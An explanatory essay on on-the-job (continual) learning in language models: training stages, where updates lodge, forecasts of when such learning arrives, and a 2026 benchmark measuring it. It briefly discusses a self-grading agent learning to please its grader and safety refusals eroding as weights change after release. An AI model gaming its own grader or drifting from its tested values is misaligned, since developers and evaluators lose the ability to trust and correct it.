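# On-the-job learning in future AI systems and what it would leave of alignment training

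## What it means for a language model to learn on the job

On-the-job learning in an AI system is lasting change in the system that comes from the work it does for users. People learn this way too. A bookkeeper, for example, learns on the job which clients pay late and which partner wants the figures early. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar products, do most of their learning beforehand. A company trains a model, tests it and releases it, and the work it does after that changes the model itself very little. Some forecasters, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expect that AI will not replace most workers until models can learn on the job.

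Learning on the job would matter for safety because it would change a model after its alignment training and most of the related testing. In alignment training, the developer, the company that trains the model, tries to give it values and limits before release. A deployer, the business or person who puts the model to work, might then keep it learning for months and end up with a system that the developer never tested in that form.

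### From raw text to a released model

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as repeated adjustment of these weights. When the model makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm changes the weights to make that mistake less likely. A trained model's response to a request comes from its weights and the text it is given.

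Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but only continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then added text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the second stage of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

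That second stage is post-training. Part of it is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that the developer has collected. Another part is reinforcement learning: the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights toward the answers that scored well. For mathematics and computer code the score can come from an automatic check. For tone, helpfulness or harm no such check exists, so developers turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes the standard recipe in three steps:

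1. The developer fine-tunes the base model on questions and answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it.
2. People compare alternative answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. The language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise the scores.

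*Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), treats RLHF as the main method for aligning a model with human preferences and values. It can take up a small share of the total effort. By Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, although the share at leading companies has grown since. A modest amount of late training can evidently change behavior a good deal, and there is no obvious reason why training after release should have less effect.

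Before release, the developer combines the model with other software to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. The software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps is called a scaffold, and a model in such a scaffold is called an agent.

After training, the weights stop changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Companies gather feedback and train improved versions separately from the deployed model, and they can test each version before it replaces the last. Outsiders often cannot tell how frequently these updates happen. Between updates, though, evaluators and the public deal with the same starting model, so an evaluation stays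 valid until that model is replaced.

### Learning that ends with the session

A model with fixed weights can still learn something during a conversation. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the instructions, the exchange so far, any documents, and its own earlier output. If a user pastes in three invoices with the firm's accounting codes and asks for the code on a fourth, a capable model will often work out the scheme from the three examples, which is called in-context learning. Early language models depended on it heavily, and Lambert recalls that users had to show them several worked examples before they would answer in the right form.

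None of this changes the model's weights. When the user opens a new session, the model no longer knows the accounting scheme, and someone has to paste the invoices in again. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a researcher who writes a paper with a model's help. For the follow-up paper, the researcher must put the first one back into the context window, unless the system has kept notes. Many chat products now keep short notes about their users. The newest models also gain from repeated practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou found that three of them improved substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

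### Continual learning, and where it can lodge

The term "continual learning" is older than language models, and researchers use it loosely. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a workable definition. An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. It is an effective one to the extent that it updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and skills efficiently, and keeps the abilities it already had. Whether updates are persistent is roughly a yes-or-no question, though a session that stays open for a whole three-month project may be persistent enough for practical purposes. On-the-job learning is continual learning from the work an agent does while deployed.

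The sequence lists five places where an update can lodge:

- the weights, when someone retrains the model, or a part of it, on records of its finished jobs;
- the context window, when a very long session, or a summary of it, carries earlier work forward;
- a memory bank outside the model, such as the CLAUDE.md text file that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses to keep instructions and lessons about a project;
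- the scaffold, when the agent or its operator rewrites the program around the model, for instance to add a checking step before it hands in work;
- the tools, when the agent writes a small program for itself and keeps it.

A model can learn through weight updates without changing its original weights. Chen and colleagues describe a family of methods that add new parameters for each new task and freeze the old ones. An adapter, for example, is a small set of trainable weights added on top of the fixed model. Removing it restores the starting model exactly. However, separate modules share less with one another, so learning one task helps less with the next.

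Not everyone would count all five. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights and excludes stored memories and document lookup, because an operator can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. That difference is real, but it is a poor way to define the concept. An agent that has followed its own notes for six months may also behave differently from the agent that evaluators saw, and a definition that leaves out the notes would exclude that change.

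### Bounded, legible, shared

The more useful question is what kind of update a system makes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the LessWrong sequence, draws three distinctions, all matters of degree.

Updates may be bounded, so that the system can move only a limited distance from the starting model, or unbounded, so that it can drift arbitrarily far. As a system with unbounded updates drifts from the version that was tested, the test results gradually become a less reliable guide to its behavior.

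Updates also differ in how legible they are. A supervisor can read, correct or delete a text note such as "this client wants prices without tax". A change spread over millions of weights is opaque with present methods, though better methods might make some weight changes readable. Some memory banks are also opaque because they store the network's internal numbers instead of text.

Finally, what a system learns may stay with one copy, such as a single firm's assistant, or pass to others. If thousands of copies read from one memory bank or receive the same new weights, a bad lesson learned by one reaches all of them.

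The post argues that the risks are much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque, because people could then neither read what had changed nor simply remove the changes. Opaque memories shared by many copies add a further danger. This seems right but incomplete, since the properties do not always occur together. A single legible line, such as "do whatever the client asks without raising objections", could change an agent's conduct across all its work. A bank of forty thousand notes is legible in principle, but perhaps nobody reads it. The post also concedes that text files are easy to copy, so an agent whose lessons are all stored in text could pass them on without anyone having to move its weights.

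### A notation for what changes

A few symbols help to keep these cases apart. Write θ₀ (theta-zero) for the weights of the starting model and Δθ (delta-theta) for all changes to the weights since release, including any adapter. Write m for what the system has stored outside its weights: notes, saved context, and lasting changes to its scaffold and tools. Together Δθ and m make up the system's acquired state. For a given request x, then,

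behavior = f(θ₀ + Δθ, m, x).

Tests before release mostly examine f(θ₀, ∅, x), where Δθ is zero and the memory is empty. An ordinary chatbot without a memory feature is still in that state when people use it, but a system that learns on the job is in that state only at the start of deployment.

The two parts of the acquired state, memory and weight changes, affect the model differently. Memory leaves θ₀ as it was and changes the information the model works from. Weight changes alter the network itself and can cause catastrophic forgetting, a long-known problem in which a network sharply loses earlier abilities when it trains on new material. This happens because the same weights serve many purposes, so an adjustment that helps with the new task can impair an old one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that refusals and other safety behavior are stored in those same weights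 and are not protected from these changes.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious a problem forgetting is for large models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and pretraining have reduced it considerably. Developers already train language models in a series of very different stages, which could not work if each stage erased the one before. Several studies have also found that a network that seems to have forgotten a task often still holds the relevant information in its inner layers, and that retraining the output layers restores much of the ability. These findings are somewhat reassuring about abilities, but less so about a refusal that stops working while the system is in use, even if the developer could later restore it.

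To say how far a system has moved, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It compares the probabilities that two models give to the same possible answers. If P(y) is the probability of answer y under one model and Q(y) its probability under the other, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as they part.

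Suppose that a starting model refuses a request 90 percent of the time and complies 10 percent of the time, and that after months of work the system refuses only half the time. With the updated system as P and the starting model as Q, the divergence is about 0.51 (in natural logarithms). With the roles exchanged, it is about 0.37. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although engineers often call it one. Developers already use it during RLHF. As Lambert explains, they usually subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, so that the model cannot raise its score by moving far from the starting model.

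KL divergence is therefore a natural candidate for the "limited distance" in a bounded update, and some evidence suggests that it tracks forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, sometimes by supervised fine-tuning and sometimes by reinforcement learning, then retested it on unrelated benchmarks. At equal success on the new task, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them substantially. KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a toy image-recognition network. Reinforcement learning probably causes less forgetting because it works on answers the model already gives fairly often, so it changes the model in small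 steps.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation between divergence and forgetting, 0.52, and some cases in which a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting. Divergence is also difficult to use as a safety limit because it is averaged over whatever prompts the researcher chooses. A system could stay close to its starting model on a year of invoices and depart from it on the one request where a refusal mattered. The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* covered areas such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, so they give little direct evidence about values.

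The developer chooses the initial weights θ₀ and can test them at length, but much of the later weight change Δθ and the memory m comes from the deployer, the users and the work itself. As Δθ and m grow, how much of the model's behavior does the training that produced θ₀ still determine?

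## Patel's forecast that AI workers must learn on the job

Much of the recent talk about AI employees goes back to *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expected chatbots to become "drop-in remote workers" within a few years. They would join a firm, read its documents and messages, and work independently for weeks to complete a project. One obstacle the series described was that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, was like a smart new hire five minutes into the job, who knows nothing about the firm. Aschenbrenner thought a very long context window might be enough to give a model the knowledge it lacked.

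In April 2025, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton went further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that progress from human-written data was slowing, and that agents would have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of single conversations.

Dwarkesh Patel applied this concern to ordinary jobs in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He argued that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because the models could not improve with practice as employees do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but Patel later took it to mean AI that could completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Patel is not an AI researcher, and his evidence was largely personal. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast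 to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. Short tasks with text in and text out should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten.

### What instructions and summaries leave out

Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes alone. A child normally learns by playing, listening and adjusting. In Patel's example, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who must play Charlie Parker after only reading them. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Each new session with a model is like a new student, and the prompt is like the notes.

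Patel's main example is video editing. Over several months an editor learns what the host likes, what holds the audience and which trade-offs to make between them. His editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about them, without anyone designing exercises for each part of the work. A model might start out better than the average person, but six months later it would not have improved. For this reason Patel kept paying a person to rewrite transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, could technically do it.

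In-context learning helps only temporarily. When Patel drafts an essay with a model, he rewrites its bad first paragraphs and shows it the result. Its next suggestions improve, but the gain is lost when the session ends. To reduce this loss, Claude Code compresses a long session into a summary and continues from that. Patel found that it would often undo an improvement he and the agent had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

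A saxophone player's control of breath and lip is so hard to put into words that even a perfect note-taker could not pass it on. In the coding example, the reason for a change in a program takes one sentence to write down, and a better summary would have included it. An editor's taste probably falls somewhere between the two. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for jobs that depend on skill people cannot describe, and it is hard to say how much office work is like that.

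Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied to the essay on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but thought that current models differ from people here only in degree. On this account a person at work mostly notices that something went well or badly, from a colleague's comment or from looking at the result, and adjusts. Reinforcement learning could do much the same with a deployed model. It works less well for now because models are worse than people at two things:

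- *Self-checking.* A model has to judge whether it did well, and the judgment must hold up while training pushes the model to score highly on it. An AI editor that graded its own cuts could otherwise learn to please the grader and make worse videos.
- *Sample efficiency.* This is how much a learner gains from each example. An editor may learn a lasting lesson from one annoyed message, where a model might need hundreds.

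Greenblatt thought both were already improving. He expected that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's own podcast tasks, but AI companies had not turned it into an easy product. In many other fields, he thought other weaknesses held models back. In software, for example, they were still poor at carrying out long tasks and were often confused. Agents have since become far better programmers without learning on the job, so Greenblatt seems to have been right about software.

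If the gap is one of degree, ordinary progress can narrow it without a wholly new kind of model. Although Greenblatt disagreed with Patel about the mechanism, he shared Patel's rough date of 2032 for drastic change from AI.

### Whether training in advance can cover a job

One alternative to learning on the job is to teach a model everything it will need beforehand. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers, told Patel that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel disagreed. He estimated that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear in that case, because AI would do many subtasks passably but could not build up the context that makes someone useful to a particular firm. Nobody can test this estimate because AI progress has continued.

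Patel's second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, extends the argument to the reinforcement-learning environments that AI companies were buying in large numbers. These are artificial practice tasks with automatic scoring, used to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that the tasks are pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't, since people do not need to rehearse every program they might ever use.

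The essay gives the example of a biologist at a dinner whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are worth employing. He argues that a worker does perhaps a hundred such small tasks a day, and that they change from one day to the next, so a separate training program for each task, tailored to details such as how one laboratory prepares its slides, would not be worth building.

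Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered this in the February 2026 podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that practice tasks are not meant to cover every skill, and compared them with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad range of internet text and began to handle things it had never seen, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with roughly the right number. On this view, reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks, and broad ability should follow.

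This weakens Patel's dilemma, since practice could make a model a better learner, as schooling does for people. Patel also reads too much into the companies' spending. A company that expected on-the-job learning in three years would still have good reason to sell a model that can use Excel now. But a model with general ability still doesn't know how one laboratory stains its slides. It has to get that information after release, and Patel grants only that common tools such as browsers and terminals are worth teaching in advance.

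Richard Sutton agrees with Patel, for a more general reason. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed set out what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge can only be a rough approximation. The agent must therefore keep adjusting its knowledge to whatever part of the world it is in. Artificial training data cannot remove this need, because people have to decide which data are good. Javed's example is a drone that steers by echoes, as a bat does. Engineers could build a simulator for it only after they understood the problem themselves, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them to understand the problem first.

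Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such learners, so they have a stake in the argument. They also hold that forgetting can be cured by setting a separate learning speed for each weight and continually adding fresh random units to the network. But Javed concedes that developers couldn't simply switch these methods on in an existing model and would have to train a new one with them from the start.

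### Long context as a substitute

Amodei's other reply to Patel is that models may already have a good enough substitute for learning on the job. Training gives them far broader knowledge than any person has, and the context window lets them pick up the particulars of a job. Amodei describes learning in the context window as similar to human learning at work, but somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. A window of a million tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word) holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. Amodei thought that training and the context window together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would bring in trillions of dollars either way.

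Amodei's evidence came from coding agents. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code, and users rarely complained that the agent had not spent a year at their company. It read the existing code and set to work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of the project, and few other jobs have one. Amodei thought this supported his view, because if reading the code replaces the six months an employee would spend getting to know it, then what the employee learns in those months was already available as text.

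Both have a point, and the disagreement depends on how much of a job is written down. Patel also mentioned a 2025 trial by the evaluation organization METR in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but were about 20 percent less productive. That result is now out of date. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Coding agents can clearly be very productive without lasting memories of their own. Their productivity is much weaker evidence about editors or salespeople, whose most useful knowledge may never have been written down.

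A rough calculation shows why long context is attractive. Suppose that a worker takes in and produces 30,000 tokens of text a day, or about 22,000 words. A window of 15 million tokens would then hold

15,000,000 ÷ 30,000 = 500 days,

which is two years of working days and ample time to get to know most jobs. In January 2026 the largest windows held one or two million tokens, or about 33 to 67 working days at the same rate. Amodei regards longer windows as a matter of engineering. The main difficulty is storing the model's internal record of everything in the window, which takes up a great deal of fast memory on the chips.

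The calculation leaves out several things. An agent at work uses far more than 30,000 tokens. If each task took half a million tokens and the agent did ten tasks a day, it would fill even a 15-million-token window in three days. Video and screen images would add more. A model may also use text poorly even when it fits in the window. Patel noted that models seemed to get worse as their windows filled up, which Amodei attributed to companies training models on shorter texts than they later let users supply. And a person who read a manual a year ago has usually kept the skill after forgetting the words, while a model with the manual in its window must work out the skill from the text each time. However, a worker does not need perfect recall, so a system that retained much less than the full record might still be good enough.

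In practice an agent would have to throw most of the record away and keep notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post from early 2026, describes how this could work without any breakthrough. After each task the model writes two things. One is a set of short memories that stay in its context window, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German". The other is detailed documentation, kept on disk, which it can look up when needed. The post assumes a window of a million tokens, half of it reserved for the current task. If the agent adds 1,000 tokens of memories per task and does ten tasks a day, then

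500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

pass before it runs out of room. With only 1,000 new tokens a day, it could go on for 500 days. By then the developer would probably have released a better model, which could take over the notes and shorten them.

Having models write notes for later copies already works to some extent. The post blames the remaining failures on models being bad at writing notes and at knowing when to ignore them. For example, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, would bring up a remembered detail in conversations where it did not belong. To write a good note, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and how that copy will read the note. The post suggests training this skill directly. A developer would have one copy finish a task and write notes, give those notes to new copies working on related and unrelated tasks, and reward the whole chain for good results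 and short notes. The author had not tried it.

According to a sponsor's message published with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, his team uses an agent called Grok Bot to help edit interviews. It reads the transcript, consults a file of Patel's preferences, suggests edits and sends him its choice of clips. An advertisement is poor evidence of how well the agent works, and Patel still employs human editors, but the agent is using written notes to do part of the job he had used as his example.

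When an agent learns through notes and long context, its weights don't change (Δθ = 0), and everything it learns goes into the memory m, mostly as legible text. But each new model inherits the old one's notes, so the memory can remain in use after the starting model that wrote it has been replaced. A developer who tests the new model with an empty memory will not see how it behaves with the memory it will have when deployed.

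### When it might arrive

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He saw no obvious way to build such learning into existing models, but seven years is a long time in this field; GPT-1 had only just appeared seven years earlier. In December he expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he expected reaching the human level to take another five to ten years.

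Others in the field were divided. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that models' inability to learn on the job was a major obstacle. Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert thought the problem was a distraction because larger systems would behave as if they learned like people without anyone solving it separately. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also answered Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argued that models could transform the economy without continual learning.

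Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, made the most important objection to Patel's date. In a comment on the June essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave even odds of human-like on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel. He did not claim to know how to build it, but he expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first and then speed up AI research, so that a method otherwise expected in 2032 would arrive years earlier. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, both *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's essays assume that AI will rapidly improve AI.

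*AI 2027* describes a gradual change in which developers add a training run on fresh data every week, then every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work, until a better method replaces this. A later comment under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, evidently also by Kokotajlo, adds that a large group of agents could learn quickly even if each one learned slowly. The group might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it, build the practice tasks and run the training. The comment makes an exception for learning to win a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

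In December Patel called it "super implausible" that automated researchers would solve the problem. He said people had been trying to discover how humans learn for most of a century, and he did not see how a system without a child's ability to learn would succeed. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because researchers can study an ability they lack, just as engineers who cannot fly design aircraft. The objection would be stronger if good research itself depended on learning over months, which it may well do.

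Patel put the question to three more researchers in September 2026: John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI; Beren Millidge of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported their forecasts in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"). All three found a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity within two years credible. They also expected the time between model releases to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and finally an hour, at which point continual learning would be solved. O'Neill warned that hundreds of small updates make a model forget. Hourly releases would make it harder to separate the starting model from what it learned later, and would leave a developer very little time for tests.

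The forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning in any white-collar job by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2025 | Even odds of such learning by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Five to ten more years to human-level continual learning |
| Douglas | By January 2026 | A satisfying solution during 2026 |
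| Amodei | February 2026 | A good chance of a solution in one to two years; about even odds of an AI video editor as good as a person with six months' experience in one to three |
| Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill | September 2026 | An all-round AI office worker in one to two years; AI better than the top human experts in three to five |

Amodei's forecast is the easiest to compare with Patel's because both concern the same video editor. Amodei put the likely date between 2027 and 2029, three to five years before Patel's. He called this a hunch, but was at least 95 percent confident that it would happen within ten years.

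### Copies that pool what they learn

Patel expected progress to be slow at first and then very fast. Copies of an AI could merge what they had learned, whereas a human bookkeeper has to teach colleagues one at a time. A single model would then, in effect, be learning every job in the economy at once. In June 2025 Patel thought such a system might soon become a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, even if nobody improved the underlying algorithms again. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", because the gains would come from AI working throughout the economy.

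Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ before long, about 3,300 times as many. If an AI learned as much from each operation as a person does, a single training run could give it thousands of lifetimes of experience. Greenblatt concluded that matching human learning with no more computation than a brain uses would produce vastly superhuman AI almost at once. He therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn that efficiently, making up the difference with more data and computing power. If human-like learning turned out to need much more computation than a brain uses, the intelligence explosion would be slower.

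By December Patel himself had become more cautious about the explosion. In the full version of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see almost nothing that the others had missed. He guessed that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies. With an exponent of 0.1, for instance, a thousand times as many copies would only double the benefit. He also thought that continual learning would improve in stages and that competitors would copy each advance, so no company would pull far ahead.

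Pooling could also make a model worse at some jobs. What a video editor learns about Patel's taste is valuable because it is particular to him, and it could make the same model worse for another podcast. Javed raised a similar objection to models that learn from all their users together, telling Sequoia Capital that someone who wants to teach a model something specific does not want to compete with 100,000 other people over what it learns. Copies could usefully share general skills, but much of the knowledge that Patel says makes employees useful would have to stay with one copy, or at least with one client.

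### The revision of November 2026

Patel has since changed his forecast considerably. On November 13, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027, based partly on METR's findings at Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Patel among several people who were reconsidering their dates after METR's report.

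The new forecast implies an earlier date for on-the-job learning too. An AI that matched the best video editors would have to do what they do, including getting to know a client over several months, so the earlier estimate of even odds by 2032 no longer fits. Patel changed his forecast for essentially the reason Kokotajlo had given, which Patel had rejected at the time. AI had made rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and Patel now thought that AI research was similar. He expected AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and then to make a great deal of progress in a single year.

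His view of existing models has hardly changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published on November 24, he repeated that they are less productive because they learn poorly, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". So with five weeks of 2026 left, he did not think Douglas's prediction had come true.

A listener, Cindy Wu, had objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, and that Patel had skipped over it. Patel replied that good measures of general progress exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters a video game it has never played. The second measure comes close to testing the ability he finds missing, so automated researchers could work on it directly. But games provide a score, while Patel's editors learned from remarks, reactions and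 their own sense of what worked. It is uncertain whether a method developed on games would carry over to that kind of feedback. At the September round table, Millidge described a scenario he thought unlikely, in which the world might still look ordinary in 2036: AI excels at everything people can put into a test, but continual learning stays unsolved and a gap between practice and reality holds everything else back.

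Forecasters still disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reported on November 27 that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

The new route also changes where a system's abilities would come from. In Patel's June 2025 account, AI workers gain most of their competence after release, from the jobs they do. In the November 2026 account, automated researchers inside AI companies first build much stronger models, so more of the competence would already be in the starting weights when the developer does alignment training and testing. Those models would presumably also learn faster on the job, and could end up further from the version the developer tested.

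## Tests of how much AI systems learn while working

Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, cannot measure how much a system learns on the job. Each problem stands alone, so a strong starting model can score well without learning anything. In 2026 several research groups built benchmarks in which problems come in sequence and the earlier ones contain information that helps with the later ones.

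### Separating experience from ability

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) sets six tasks of this kind. In one, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The researchers gave the columns obscure names and planted traps, such as listing prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher if the system used fewer queries. Once the system has worked out that "vrf" marks a verified purchase, it can answer a later question about such purchases with one query instead of two or three. After question 20, the researchers alter the database, so some of what the system has learned is now wrong.

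The other tasks are fixing bugs in two open-source programs, forecasting sales for a furniture retailer, mapping which radio channels are in use, estimating survival from a fictional disease, and playing poker against opponents with fixed habits. In each, a pattern runs through the whole sequence that the system can discover but could not have known from pretraining. Two or three specialists in the field checked that each task was realistic and that experience should help.

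To separate learning from ability, the researchers compare two versions of each system. One keeps its experience of earlier problems, while the other starts every problem with an empty memory. The gain is then

gain = score with retained experience − score of the same system with its memory wiped.

In the earlier notation, this compares f(θ₀, m, x) with f(θ₀, ∅, x). Problems that are hard for the starting model are hard in both versions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel.

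The radio task makes a good worked example. The system receives 90 scans, one after another, and after each it reports which parts of the band are occupied. Transmitters can fall silent for long periods, so a system that sees only the current scan will miss some of them. Each report scores between 0 and 1, depending on how closely it matches the truth. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with all the earlier scans in its context window, scored 46.2 out of 90. With its memory wiped it scored 19.8. Therefore

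gain = 46.2 − 19.8 = 26.4, and

share of performance acquired in use = 26.4 ÷ 46.2 ≈ 57 percent.

Asawa and colleagues instead rank systems by the share of the possible improvement they achieved, which here is 26.4 ÷ (90 − 19.8), or about 38 percent. The 57 percent is the share of the system's final score that came from that improvement.

### What the systems gained

The researchers tested twelve combinations of a model and a memory method, using five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI current in spring 2026. The simplest method kept the full record of earlier problems in the context window. Another gave the model a notepad to rewrite as it worked. Mem0, a memory product, automatically extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. A method called ACE updates a playbook after every problem. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex compress the conversation when it grows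 too long. All of these store experience in the memory m and do not change the weights.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record came first, achieving 25.4 percent of the available improvement. The table shows its scores on each task and the share acquired in use, calculated as in the radio example.

| Task | Score with memory wiped | Score with experience | Share acquired in use |
|---|---|---|---|
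| Radio channels (out of 90) | 19.8 | 36.6 | 46% |
| Bug fixing (out of 19) | 7.1 | 9.8 | 28% |
| Disease survival (out of about 3.2) | 0.58 | 0.76 | 24% |
| Database questions (out of 40) | 6.5 | 15.0 | 56% |
| Poker (big blinds won in 120 hands) | 317 | 340 | 7% |
| Sales forecasting (out of 12) | 5.2 | 10.0 | 48% |

The shares average 35 percent. The gains on disease survival and poker are about the size of their margins of error, and counting both as zero would lower the average to 30 percent. The headline figure of 25.4 percent also depends heavily on sales forecasting, where the system achieved 71 percent of the possible improvement, compared with an average of 16 percent on the other five tasks.

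More capable models did not always learn more. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger and more capable model than Sonnet, achieved 19.5 percent with the same full record. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved 6.2 percent, well below the 16.4 percent of the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record works better than using systems built to manage memory. With GPT-5.4, ACE achieved 8.6 percent and the notepad 7.8, compared with 20.1 for the full record, and ACE cost more than three times as much to run. But Mem0 achieved 20.2 percent with the same model, so the conclusion does not hold for every memory system. Notes also produced the best result on sales forecasting, where the system had to combine figures from many years.

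These results are discouraging for the plan in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, which relies on models writing good notes for later copies. They also don't offer much of an alternative, because the sequences contained between 12 and 120 problems, and a full record of several months' work would not fit in any existing context window.

### When experience makes a system worse

In 16 of the 72 pairings of system and task, the system scored lower with its experience than without it, though some of these drops were small enough to be noise. The largest drop was in poker, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds with a notepad and 317 with its memory wiped. The opponent's style changes four times during the task, and the notepad may have hurt because notes about a player who calls every bet are bad advice against an aggressive one. Asawa and colleagues do not analyze this case.

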